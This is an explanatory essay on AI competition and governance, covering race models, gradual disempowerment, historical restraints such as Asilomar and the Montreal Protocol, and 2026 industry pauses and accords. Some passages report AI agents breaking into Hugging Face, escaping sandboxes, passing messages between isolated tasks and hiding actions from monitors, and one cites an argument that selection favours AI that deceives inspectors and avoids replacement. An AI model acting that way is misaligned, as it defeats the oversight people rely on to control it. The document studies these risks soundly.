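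### Does a shared fear of disaster stop the race?

The teams in the 2013 model know that a disaster would ruin them, and they cut corners anyway. But fear of disaster can change the kind of game two companies are playing. Suppose each gets 6 if both hold back. If only one races, it wins a prize worth 10 and the other gets nothing. If both race, each has an even chance of the prize. Whether one company races or both do, there is a probability *p* of a disaster that leaves both with nothing.

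If *p* is 20%, racing alone is worth 8 rather than 6, and racing against a rival who races is worth 4 rather than 0. The companies are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back.

If *p* is 50%, racing alone is worth only 5, so a company that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too. If it expects its rival to race, it should race, since 2.5 is better than nothing. This is a *coordination game*, in which the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, reaches this conclusion for AGI, according to a summary by the economist David Tan. Mutual restraint becomes stable when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

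Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of disaster no longer deters companies once a race is under way. If your rival is going to deploy its system regardless, a disaster may happen whether or not you deploy yours, so the risk cancels out of your decision. Tan calls the result a "suicide region", in which companies deploy AI even though they expect to lose by it, and he finds that worse potential disasters make this region larger. He also expects that smaller accidents along the way wouldn't deter anyone.

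The cancellation depends on two assumptions, that second place is worth almost nothing and that one company's restraint leaves the risk unchanged. Suppose second place is worth 4, one company racing alone causes a disaster 20% of the time, and two racing companies cause one 60% of the time. Against a rival who races, holding back is then worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, which is more than the 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 from racing, where 7 is the average value of first and second place. Only a few companies can build the most advanced systems, so one of them slowing down would probably reduce the risk at least a little.

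*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A firm that gets ahead of safety research risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

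In the model, the firms' behavior depends on how dangerous racing is, measured by a single hazard rate. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, racing at full speed regardless of the rival is no longer stable, but keeping pace with safety research is. Between these boundaries, either is possible. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. The difference is only 1.5%, but it is enough to keep the leader racing unless it expects its rival to slow down as well.

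Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If *g* rose to 0.9, the boundaries would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and a hazard of 0.9 would be far above both. But a firm already far ahead of safety research may keep racing, because it would lose too much by waiting for the research to catch up. It is therefore easier to agree on a safe pace early, before any firm gets that far ahead.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress makes restraint harder. If *g* is 0.5 and a firm can conceal its work for a year, it can gain the equivalent of six months at full speed before its rival responds. Information helps in this model because firms can use it to catch a rival cheating. It does harm in the 2013 model, where teams can use it only to decide how many corners to cut. Today's developers release one AI system after another and watch each other closely, so the newer model is more realistic for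 now. The older one might fit better if a single system could put its owner permanently ahead.

Nobody knows how likely an AI disaster is, so companies act on their own beliefs about the risk. An executive who thinks a disaster is very unlikely will see a prisoner's dilemma, while a more frightened executive will see a coordination game. States face the same problem. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China and finds that cooperation would produce the most growth, but that each would sabotage the other if they interacted only once.

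### Can talk of a race create one?

If companies or states are playing a coordination game, false beliefs about a rival can do as much damage as true ones. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses a bank run to explain how expectations can fulfil themselves. When enough customers think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, a government that wrongly believes its rival is racing may start to race, which gives the rival a good reason to race too.

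Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, made this case about the United States and China in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He saw little evidence that China's leaders were trying to win a race to superintelligence, and warned that American talk of such a race could bring one about. Something similar had happened before. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States.

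Some of the people who talk about a race have an interest in it, since a company that says it is saving its country from a rival can ask for subsidies and lighter rules. But OpenAI's Dean Ball told Berruezo (2026), in *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"*, that a race was the wrong way to look at AI. The public doesn't seem eager to race either. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. The teacher's students ask why anyone is still building it, and the usual answer is that somebody else would build it anyway.

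A race doesn't end when someone shows that it began with a false belief. In a bank run, even a customer who knows the bank was sound should withdraw their savings once others are withdrawing theirs. American AI companies also compete with each other for customers and investors, so their rivalry would continue even if nobody mentioned China. The rhetoric argument is a good reason to check what rivals are doing before racing against them, but it gives a company already in a close race no safe way to stop.

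People don't all behave as the simplest models predict. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development each round. The unsafe choice moves a company 1.5 steps forward instead of one and always brings a larger reward in that round, but it raises the risk that the winner will suffer a setback at the end. Human players chose a wider range of strategies than language models, which tended towards extremes. If companies ask AI for strategic advice, the race may be fiercer or more cautious than people would have chosen.

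Researchers could tell whether AI competition is a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game by watching what a developer does after it verifies that its main rival has slowed down. In a prisoner's dilemma it should press ahead and take the lead, and in a coordination game it should slow down too. A pause after a company's own accident, such as OpenAI's in 2026, is weak evidence either way because the company had its own reasons to stop. Researchers could also check whether companies test their models for less time before release when the gap with their rivals narrows. If they do, that would support the model by Armstrong and colleagues. If testing time stays the same, something other than the race must be setting the level of caution.

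### The company that does better without its managers

Companies could delegate their decisions to AI even without a race between developers. In his Hyperdimensional essay on human primacy, Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts, invest its money and manufacture its products. They do all this better than even AI-assisted people can. Human managers only slow the company down, so its owners have a strong incentive to remove them. If the same thing happens throughout the economy, people will lose control of commerce even though no AI has rebelled and nobody wanted this outcome.

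Suppose the pharmacy chain that once employed Ana does this, while a competing chain keeps its managers. The chains start out equal in size, but the automated one grows by 12% a year and the other by 8%. After 20 years the automated chain has about 67% of their combined business, and after 50 years it has 86%. Neither owner has to choose automation for the whole industry, because customers gradually move to the chain with cheaper medicine. With a growth advantage of four percentage points, though, this takes decades, and a tax or insurance premium that removed the advantage would stop it.

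Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, takes the argument further in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Evolution by natural selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in success, and he argues that AI systems will have all three. Developers build many different systems, base new ones on those that did well, and drop the rest. Hendrycks expects this process to favour systems that are good at gaining influence and avoiding replacement, including by deceiving people. He calls such systems selfish in the biological sense, meaning they behave in ways that spread their own traits, whether or not they feel anything.

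Selection on its own doesn't favour selfishness, however. Dogs have also been selected over thousands of generations, and most are friendly because people chose which ones to breed. Whether selection makes AI systems friendly or selfish depends on who chooses them and what the choosers can see. A hospital can reject diagnostic software that misses tumours, but it will have more trouble rejecting software that has learned to look careful during inspections. If such software sells better, buyers will be selecting for deception without knowing it.

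Removing the managers in Ball's example doesn't remove the shareholders, who could still replace the AI or tell it to pursue something other than profit. Most shareholders already leave management to others, and Ana's pension fund may own shares in a thousand companies she couldn't name. But shareholders can use this power only if they can tell when something is wrong. And if a rival's AI is slightly more profitable than human managers, shareholders who insist on keeping them will earn less.

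### Losing influence a little at a time

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from companies to society. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them, by voting, striking or shopping elsewhere. They think it matters more that these systems have always needed people in order to work. If AI does the work, that need disappears, and the deliberate controls weaken too.

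People have money to spend mainly because other people need their labour. About 60% of US national income has long gone to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Because Ana can pay for coffee, a café sells the kind she likes. If wages disappeared, businesses would have less reason to care what she likes and more reason to serve other businesses, including those run by AI. The change could start before AI can do the work, because students and employers would stop investing in skills they expected machines to take over. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules when they hire people, but not when they use AI.

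Owning shares might protect people for a while. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth but still lost power to entrepreneurs. They also distinguish losing influence from becoming poorer. People could grow richer every year while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, or AI businesses could eventually outbid them for land and energy until people struggled to buy food.

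Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief could harm its followers, but one that ruined them completely tended to die out too. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could keep a harmful one going even if it ruined the people who believed it. An early and mostly harmless example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted its outbursts online and journalists wrote about them, and these texts became training data for later models. Users could then get a similar personality out of other companies' models with a short prompt.

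Governments need taxes, soldiers and officials, and Ball's argument about rulers who could do without them applies here too. Kulveit and colleagues cite as evidence *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and are often less responsive to citizens whose taxes they don't need. They also expect AI to help write and interpret laws, which could become too complicated for anyone to follow without AI.

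Using one system to keep another in check can make people more dependent on a system that is weakening for the same reasons. If the government taxed AI companies and sent Ana a monthly payment, that would solve her money problem, but she would then depend on a government that no longer depended on her. The companies could also spend their enormous profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. If the government tried to protect the public by controlling what AI systems said, it would gain more power over how people think.

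Everyone's influence could decline as people delegate to AI, even if each system is perfectly aligned and does exactly what its user asks. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in permanent disempowerment or even extinction, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it. The outcome would resemble the strongest form of handover, except that nobody would have checked the AI or voted for the handover.

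The historical evidence is less one-sided than this suggests. Norway has remained a democracy while earning vast sums from oil since the 1970s, though it had strong institutions before it found the oil, and its citizens still work and pay taxes. Retired people in rich countries do little work, but they vote in large numbers and governments look after their pensions well. Formal rights evidently protect some people whose work the state doesn't need, but no country has tried relying on those rights when almost nobody works.

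Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios leave out opposition. He argues that they include only feedback that makes things worse, so society slides towards catastrophe while hardly anyone resists. In practice, technologies meet strikes, lawsuits, boycotts and new political parties, and people may react to AI before it has done much of what they fear. Leaving out such opposition is a serious gap in a prediction of irreversible decline. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they explain why it would be difficult without showing that it would fail. Jedlička expects conflict but doesn't promise that resistance would go well. A society could fight bitterly over AI and still end up with less control over it.

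### Does slow adoption leave room for control?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the best-known alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products, which is slower, and from adoption, which is slowest because people have to change how they work. Electric power followed this pattern. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but American factories saw the big gains only in the 1920s, after owners had rearranged their buildings around separate electric motors.

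Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to take decades to spread, especially where mistakes can kill people. They think that as machines do more of the work, people will spend more of their time specifying tasks and supervising the results. They argue that engineers can limit what a system has access to, monitor it and shut it down, as they do with other dangerous machines, so keeping control of a superintelligence doesn't depend entirely on giving it the right goals.

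In later writing, they explained that a "normal" technology can still be important, as electricity and the internet were. In late 2025 they wrote a joint article with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has superintelligence arriving within a few years. Both sides agreed that if developers built and deployed AGI in the strong sense this decade, its effects would not be normal. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how soon that will happen.

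AI companies are the most important exception to slow adoption. Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research that Claude leads rose steeply within months. A company that builds AI can let its engineers use it without persuading a hospital board or waiting for a regulator. Slow adoption may protect patients and borrowers for many years but do little to slow the research that produces the next systems.

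Slow change also only partly answers a theory of gradual disempowerment. If each year's delegation is small and sensible, people may accept over thirty years what they would have refused all at once. The extra time helps only if they use it to change the rules.

Rules can change which companies win. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after another car hit her. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following year. Waymo, a rival with a better safety record, kept expanding. Competition rewarded caution here because the state could take a careless company off the road and passengers could choose a competitor.

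The law is also an obstacle to Ball's fully automated company. Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, requires every company director to be a human. This rule doesn't guarantee human control, because directors could approve whatever the AI proposed, but it gives courts and shareholders someone to question. Governments could also refuse to let AI systems own property, one of the limits Kulveit and colleagues suggest. AI-run companies could still trade with each other, but the profits would legally belong to people.

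Countries compete as well. If one country insists on human managers and its neighbour doesn't, the neighbour may grow faster, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that the strongest economies would then be the ones where people had the least power. A large country can reduce this pressure by applying its rules to everything sold there, wherever the seller is based, but it can't apply them to a foreign army. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* says that human institutions should keep their primacy in world affairs, and accepts that protecting individual autonomy may sometimes mean less security and slower economic growth. A country deciding whether to accept those losses while a rival refuses to faces the same problem of trust as the racing companies.

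Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements that could help settle the question, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and whether elections still change what governments do. A rising share of AI decisions wouldn't prove much by itself, since people might be delegating tasks like setting bus timetables while still choosing the aims. Comparing companies that keep human managers with similar ones that don't, under the same laws, would reveal more. If the companies with human managers steadily lost customers even where regulators made both groups pay for the harm they caused, that would be strong evidence for Ball and Hendrycks. If a government took a decision back from AI after something went wrong, and kept control of it even though delegating was cheaper, that would be evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor.

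## Have powerful technologies been steered before, and is AI being steered now?

Countries have had to trust their rivals over dangerous technologies before, with mixed results. In 1972 governments agreed to give up biological weapons, but the Soviet Union went on to build an enormous secret programme. In 1987 governments agreed to cut the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and for the most part they did. Anyone who hopes to steer AI needs to know why the second agreement worked better. But some writers doubt that people steer technology at all, which would mean the successes were mostly luck.

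### Does technology follow its own course?

*Technological determinism* is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and that societies have to adapt to it. Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul wrote about technology in roughly this way in the mid-twentieth century, describing people as parts of a system that nobody controls. A later generation of sociologists objected that when they studied real inventions closely, they found people with interests and ideas making the decisions.

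Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker made this case with the bicycle in 1984. In the 1880s, athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and daring, while many other people wanted one that wouldn't throw them over the handlebars. Makers tried many designs before the low "safety bicycle" became the standard. Air-filled tyres were introduced to soften the ride on bumpy roads, and racing cyclists laughed at them until riders who used them started winning.

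The tyres are also evidence for the determinists, because after those races no serious competitor could do without them. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, bases his theory of *military–economic adaptationism* on this kind of pressure. In *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, an interview with Rob Wiblin, he argues that a new technology only gives societies an option, but military and economic competition pushes them to take it.

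In Japan, foreign competition ended centuries of limits on technology. The country's rulers had been able to keep those limits because no stronger rival threatened them until 1853, when Commodore Perry of the US Navy sailed into Tokyo Bay with steam warships. The United States forced Japan to open to trade, and within 15 years the country had a new government that was rushing to catch up. Yet competition determined only part of what followed. Japan needed a modern navy, but no foreign power forced it to write a constitution modelled on Prussia's.

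Dafoe accepts that people have some influence over how a technology develops, who develops it and what they use it for first. He warns campaigners not to put their effort where the system will counteract it equally. He points out that AI researchers had the main ideas behind neural networks long before computers were cheap enough to make them useful, and that once computing was cheap, somebody was bound to try them. If so, suppressing an idea achieves little, though controlling the supply of computing power might achieve more. The theory is convenient for a company in the race, but Dafoe drew it from his academic research, and we can use history to check its claim that people who hold back lose to people who don't.

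### Easy to change, but nobody knows why

Even when competition leaves people free to choose, they may not know what to choose until it is too late. *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) calls this the "dilemma of control". As Evgeny Morozov quotes Collingridge in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time everyone can see the need, Collingridge argued, change has become slow and expensive.

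Cars followed this pattern. In 1908 governments could easily have changed how people built and used them, but nobody could have predicted the smog over Los Angeles. By the 1950s, when a chemist traced the smog to exhaust fumes, the city had grown up around the car.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that the dilemma is real but less crippling than Collingridge thought. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. For example, a new kind of engine still burns fuel, and chemists already know what the fumes do. In other cases the danger is hard to predict but easy to guard against. Nobody can calculate every way a nuclear reactor might fail, but there are few reactors and experts run them, so regulators can require several layers of protection.

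The difficult cases are technologies that people can use for almost anything, because the harm depends on what they decide to do, and groups of different technologies that share one name. The article puts AI in the second category, which is right for the word "AI", since it covers both an X-ray reader and an agent that writes its successor's code. But the most advanced models look more like nuclear power. A handful of skilled companies train them in a small number of huge data centres, so a government would know where to impose precautions. Choosing the precautions would be harder, because engineers understand how a reactor melts down far better than how an AI system might escape human control.

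Collingridge wanted people to prefer choices they could easily undo, rather than rely on better forecasting. A hospital that adopts a program that reads X-rays could follow his advice by continuing to pay radiologists and keeping them in practice, so that it can drop the program if it starts missing tumours.

### Changing direction instead of speed

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed the *technological completion conjecture*, which holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could give them. Even if this is true, *Differential technological development* explains that people could still influence the order in which technologies arrive. For example, the world is safer if a broad vaccine arrives before anyone can engineer a new virus than if it arrives afterward.

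In *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, including Dafoe, develop this into a policy of speeding up technologies that reduce the risks of other technologies, and sometimes delaying the risky ones. The helpful technologies can make a dangerous one safer, defend people against it or replace it. Solar panels, for example, can replace coal, and early government subsidies helped cut their price by about 90% during the 2010s. The subsidies came long after coal had become part of the economy, when Collingridge's dilemma would suggest that it was too late.

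The economist Daron Acemoglu explains why a push of this kind can last. Companies do research where they expect profits, and they expect profits from whichever technology is already ahead. In a 2012 model of clean and dirty energy, Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and two colleagues showed that a temporary subsidy can permanently redirect research, provided customers are willing to switch between the two.

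In an invented example, the quality of electric cars is 60, the quality of petrol cars is 100, and whichever kind researchers work on improves by 5% a year. Without a subsidy, researchers work on petrol cars, which sell better. A subsidy that moves them all to electric cars closes the gap in about ten and a half years. It can then end, because electric cars now outsell petrol cars even without it. If the government waits ten years before starting the subsidy, petrol cars will have reached 163 and catching up will take about twenty and a half years.

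Acemoglu wants to apply this to AI. In *Power and Progress* (2023), he and Simon Johnson argue that companies put too much effort into replacing workers and too little into giving them new things to do. A pharmacy chain could buy a program that does Ana's job, or one that warns her about dangerous drug combinations she would have missed. Taxes favour the first program. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% but equipment and software at about 5%, so an employer could save money by automating a job even if the machine was no better at it.

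Redirecting research is attractive because it needs no agreement with rivals. A country that pays for better defences against AI hackers is safer whether or not anyone else does the same. But AI is harder to redirect than energy. Coal and solar power come from different machines, whereas the same language model can advise a pharmacist or replace her. Safety research can also speed up the whole field. For example, training models on human preferences, which some researchers developed partly to align AI, also turned clumsy text generators into popular products. So directed innovation can strongly influence which products companies build on the leading models, but it has less effect on how powerful those models become, and limiting that power requires someone to hold back.

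### Three restraints that held

Whether people keep an agreement to hold back depends heavily on what a rival would gain by breaking it and whether anyone would notice.

In 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten other scientists asked biologists worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They worried, for instance, that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched each experiment's risk. The riskiest permitted experiments would require sealed laboratories, and researchers would use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the advice into rules for its grant-holders in 1976, then relaxed them over the next few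 years as the feared accidents did not happen.

Scientists had something to gain by cheating. In 1977 a San Francisco group racing to clone the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that the NIH hadn't yet certified. The researchers said they destroyed the material, but the journal *Science* found out, and they soon had to explain themselves to a Senate committee. This sort of cheating is hard to profit from because scientists get little credit for a discovery until they publish how they made it. The NIH also paid for much of the research and could stop paying. And the biologists gave up very little, since most only had to wait some months and buy better equipment.

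*Social Control of Technological Risks* counts the moratorium as a success but allows that the decision to go ahead may have been a lucky gamble, because nobody could calculate the risk beforehand.

The ozone agreement required much more. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed the claim for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs. Later amendments required them to stop using these chemicals.

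The Montreal Protocol barred its members from trading CFCs with non-members, so a country that stayed out could keep making cheap CFCs but would have few buyers. Poorer countries had extra time and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the change. DuPont, the largest producer, dropped its opposition as it became more confident that it could sell substitutes. Countries therefore had little to gain from defecting, and others could detect it, because CFCs mix into the air, where any well-equipped laboratory can measure them. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. In 2019 a team with instruments in South Korea and Japan traced a large part of the rise to eastern China, and emissions from there soon fell.

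Restraint on human cloning has held even though the laws against it are patchy. Scottish scientists made 277 attempts to produce Dolly the sheep, who was born in 1996. Many countries banned the cloning of people, but the United Nations could agree only on a non-binding declaration in 2005, and the US Congress never passed a ban. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that researchers have easily got round clumsy laws on cloning by changing their methods slightly. Still, nobody has credibly shown that a cloned person exists.

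The most likely reason no one is known to have cloned a human is that hardly anyone would gain from it. A baby with the same genes as an adult wouldn't make an army stronger, and early attempts would probably kill or disable many children. An individual might gain fame, which the Chinese scientist He Jiankui seems to have wanted when he announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls. A court sent him to prison for three years. People who cite cloning as proof that humanity can reject a technology are right, but few people wanted this one much.

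### One that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, bans an entire class of weapons but does not provide for inspections. The United States had already given up its own programme in 1969, partly because President Nixon's advisers saw little use for biological weapons when the country had nuclear ones. The Soviet Union signed, then expanded its programme and hid much of it inside a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise called Biopreparat. It set up Biopreparat at about the time Berg's group was asking biologists to wait. At its peak the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people.

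Soviet leaders stood to gain a weapon that their rival had given up. Several former insiders have said they believed the Americans were cheating too, and since the treaty had no inspectors, nobody could show them otherwise.

In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some eminent Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned how big the Soviet biological weapons programme was only in 1989, when the Biopreparat scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, President Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Matthew Meselson and his colleagues then mapped where the victims had been and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. An inspector might have exposed the programme quickly.

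A treaty without inspections can still have value, because a country that sees little to gain from a weapon may give it up without supervision. As far as anyone knows, the United States kept its promise not to build such weapons, even though neither it nor the Soviet Union could check on the other. The treaty failed with the Soviet Union, which saw a great deal to gain from them.

### Is AI more like ozone or anthrax?

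On the first question, AI resembles biological weapons as the Soviet leaders saw them, and the potential gain is larger. A company that gets ahead can win customers and investors, and a state may hope for a military advantage. In the race models, a shared danger can cancel the temptation to get ahead, but only if the people in charge believe the danger is real.

On the second question, AI falls somewhere in between. Training the largest models takes data centres that use as much electricity as a city and are visible from satellites. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments could keep track of who buys them. But a data centre looks the same from above whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions, just as Biopreparat looked like a drug company, so inspectors would need records of what the chips had been doing. They would also have to keep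 up with better training methods, which let a smaller data centre do what used to take a large one.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026 and resumed on 1 October, but did not say so publicly until 23 October. A rival that wanted to match the pause and relied on public statements could have kept waiting for three weeks after it ended. OpenAI was fairly open about its pause, and a company that wanted to cheat could hide a restart for longer.

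### Companies that stop themselves

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used to promise to stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic would no longer hold back for lack of safeguards if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

This is what the race model by Armstrong and colleagues predicts, since in that model a team can take precautions only to the extent that it is ahead. Supporters of the change can argue that a careful company that stops alone loses its place to a careless one. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic has now exempted itself in that situation. Either way, the episode is a reason not to rely on a company's promise about its future behaviour when the company can rewrite it alone.

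Companies have nevertheless paused when something went wrong. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI suspended some training for two weeks. Anthropic's models had also got into outside organisations during tests, and the company stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet.

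OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, a post from October, describes the repairs. OpenAI moved training and testing into offline environments, then set teams of its own agents to break out of them. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems, reached the live internet and passed messages between tasks that OpenAI thought it had isolated. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route out that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. It restarted training 11 days after stopping it.

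The day before OpenAI published this, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

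These pauses show that a company can stop training its best models without collapsing, which people who call the race unstoppable sometimes overlook. But they don't show that a company would stop for long. OpenAI decided when to pause, what the pauses covered and when the problem was solved, and its competitors didn't have to do anything.

By comparison, aviation authorities around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people. Every airline had to stop flying it, and in the United States it stayed grounded for 20 months, until the regulator was satisfied. If one airline had grounded only its own planes for 11 days, it would have deserved some credit, but passengers on other airlines would have been no safer.

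Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposes a way to move from the first sort of pause to the second. It appeared two months after a similarly named open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that countries then cooperate too. The plan addresses both questions that mattered in the historical cases, because evaluators would make it easier to see who was cheating and coordination would reduce what a cheat could gain.

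Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. The pilot review by METR and Redwood suggests that evaluators would find problems, though they would need enough access to confirm that a fault was gone. The second step is harder because competitors who agree to slow down, and so release fewer products or release them later, may be breaking competition law. They would probably need permission from a government that has said it doesn't want to slow AI down.

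The US government has instead offered a voluntary accord, which President Trump announced on 29 September together with an executive order. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

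The signatories are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. They met officials on 3 December and set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will check that the models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and by then the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

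In early December, the accord was still largely a plan. It could become useful, because an auditor who sees every company's records could compare them. Such controls should also catch events like the Hugging Face attack. But each company hires its own auditor, as banks did before the 2008 financial crisis, and none of the milestones limits how powerful a model may be or how quickly a company may build it.

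### The case for a ban

Some people want a limit that binds everyone. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a 30-word statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, along with Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The *Pro-Human AI Declaration* of January 2026 belongs to the same movement, which wants AI to serve people and leave them in charge.

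A company that wants to sell a new drug has to prove that the drug is safe enough. With AI, the burden is on others to prove that a product is dangerous, although several developers say theirs might kill everyone and nobody yet knows how to check that a superintelligence is aligned. If a mistake could be permanent, AI developers should bear at least as heavy a burden of proof as drug companies do.

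A ban on superintelligence would also restrict less than it seems to, because it would still allow programs that read X-rays, translate text or design proteins. It offers the best chance of changing what rivals stand to gain from building one. If the American and Chinese governments both came to believe that a superintelligence would escape its makers' control, neither would want to build it first, and the ban would need much less policing.

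The weakest part of the proposal is its use of superintelligence as the threshold. Nobody can tell before training a model whether it will count as a superintelligence, and by the time they can tell, it may be too late. A law would need to limit something inspectors can measure beforehand, such as the computing power used in training. But as methods improve, the same computing power produces a stronger model, so the government would have to keep lowering the limit or the law would soon fail, much as the clumsy cloning laws did. Eventually the limit might be low enough to cover systems that no one thinks are dangerous.

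The conditions for lifting the ban are vague as well. Scientists rarely agree completely, so a few determined sceptics could keep the ban going forever, or an impatient government could declare the disagreement over. These are serious problems for a lawyer drafting the treaty, but they concern how to write a limit rather than whether there should be one.

### The case against slowing down

Opponents of slowing AI point first to the benefits people would lose. Marc Andreessen, a prominent technology investor, argued in 2023 that a slowdown would lead to deaths AI could have prevented, and he compared those deaths to murder. If AI is going to find treatments for cancer, people who could have been saved will die during each year of delay.

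If fear of another nuclear accident like Chernobyl kept a country burning coal, that precaution may well have killed more people than the accident did. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports that roughly 35 people died soon after the 1986 accident, and that scientists project about 4,000 more early deaths from cancer. It also cites an estimate that pollution from American coal power stations killed 23,600 people in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010.

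A pause could also end badly. Suppose governments stop companies from training larger models for five years but let factories go on making chips. When the pause ends, someone could use five years' worth of chips at once, and AI capabilities would jump suddenly instead of improving gradually. Governments could avoid this by limiting chip production too, but that would be a much bigger intervention.

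The US government's argument is mainly about national leadership and prosperity. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump called AI "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements" that need careful management. He said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow anything to control or stifle AI, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. He also said that Americans invented AI and that it is bringing extraordinary growth to people everywhere.

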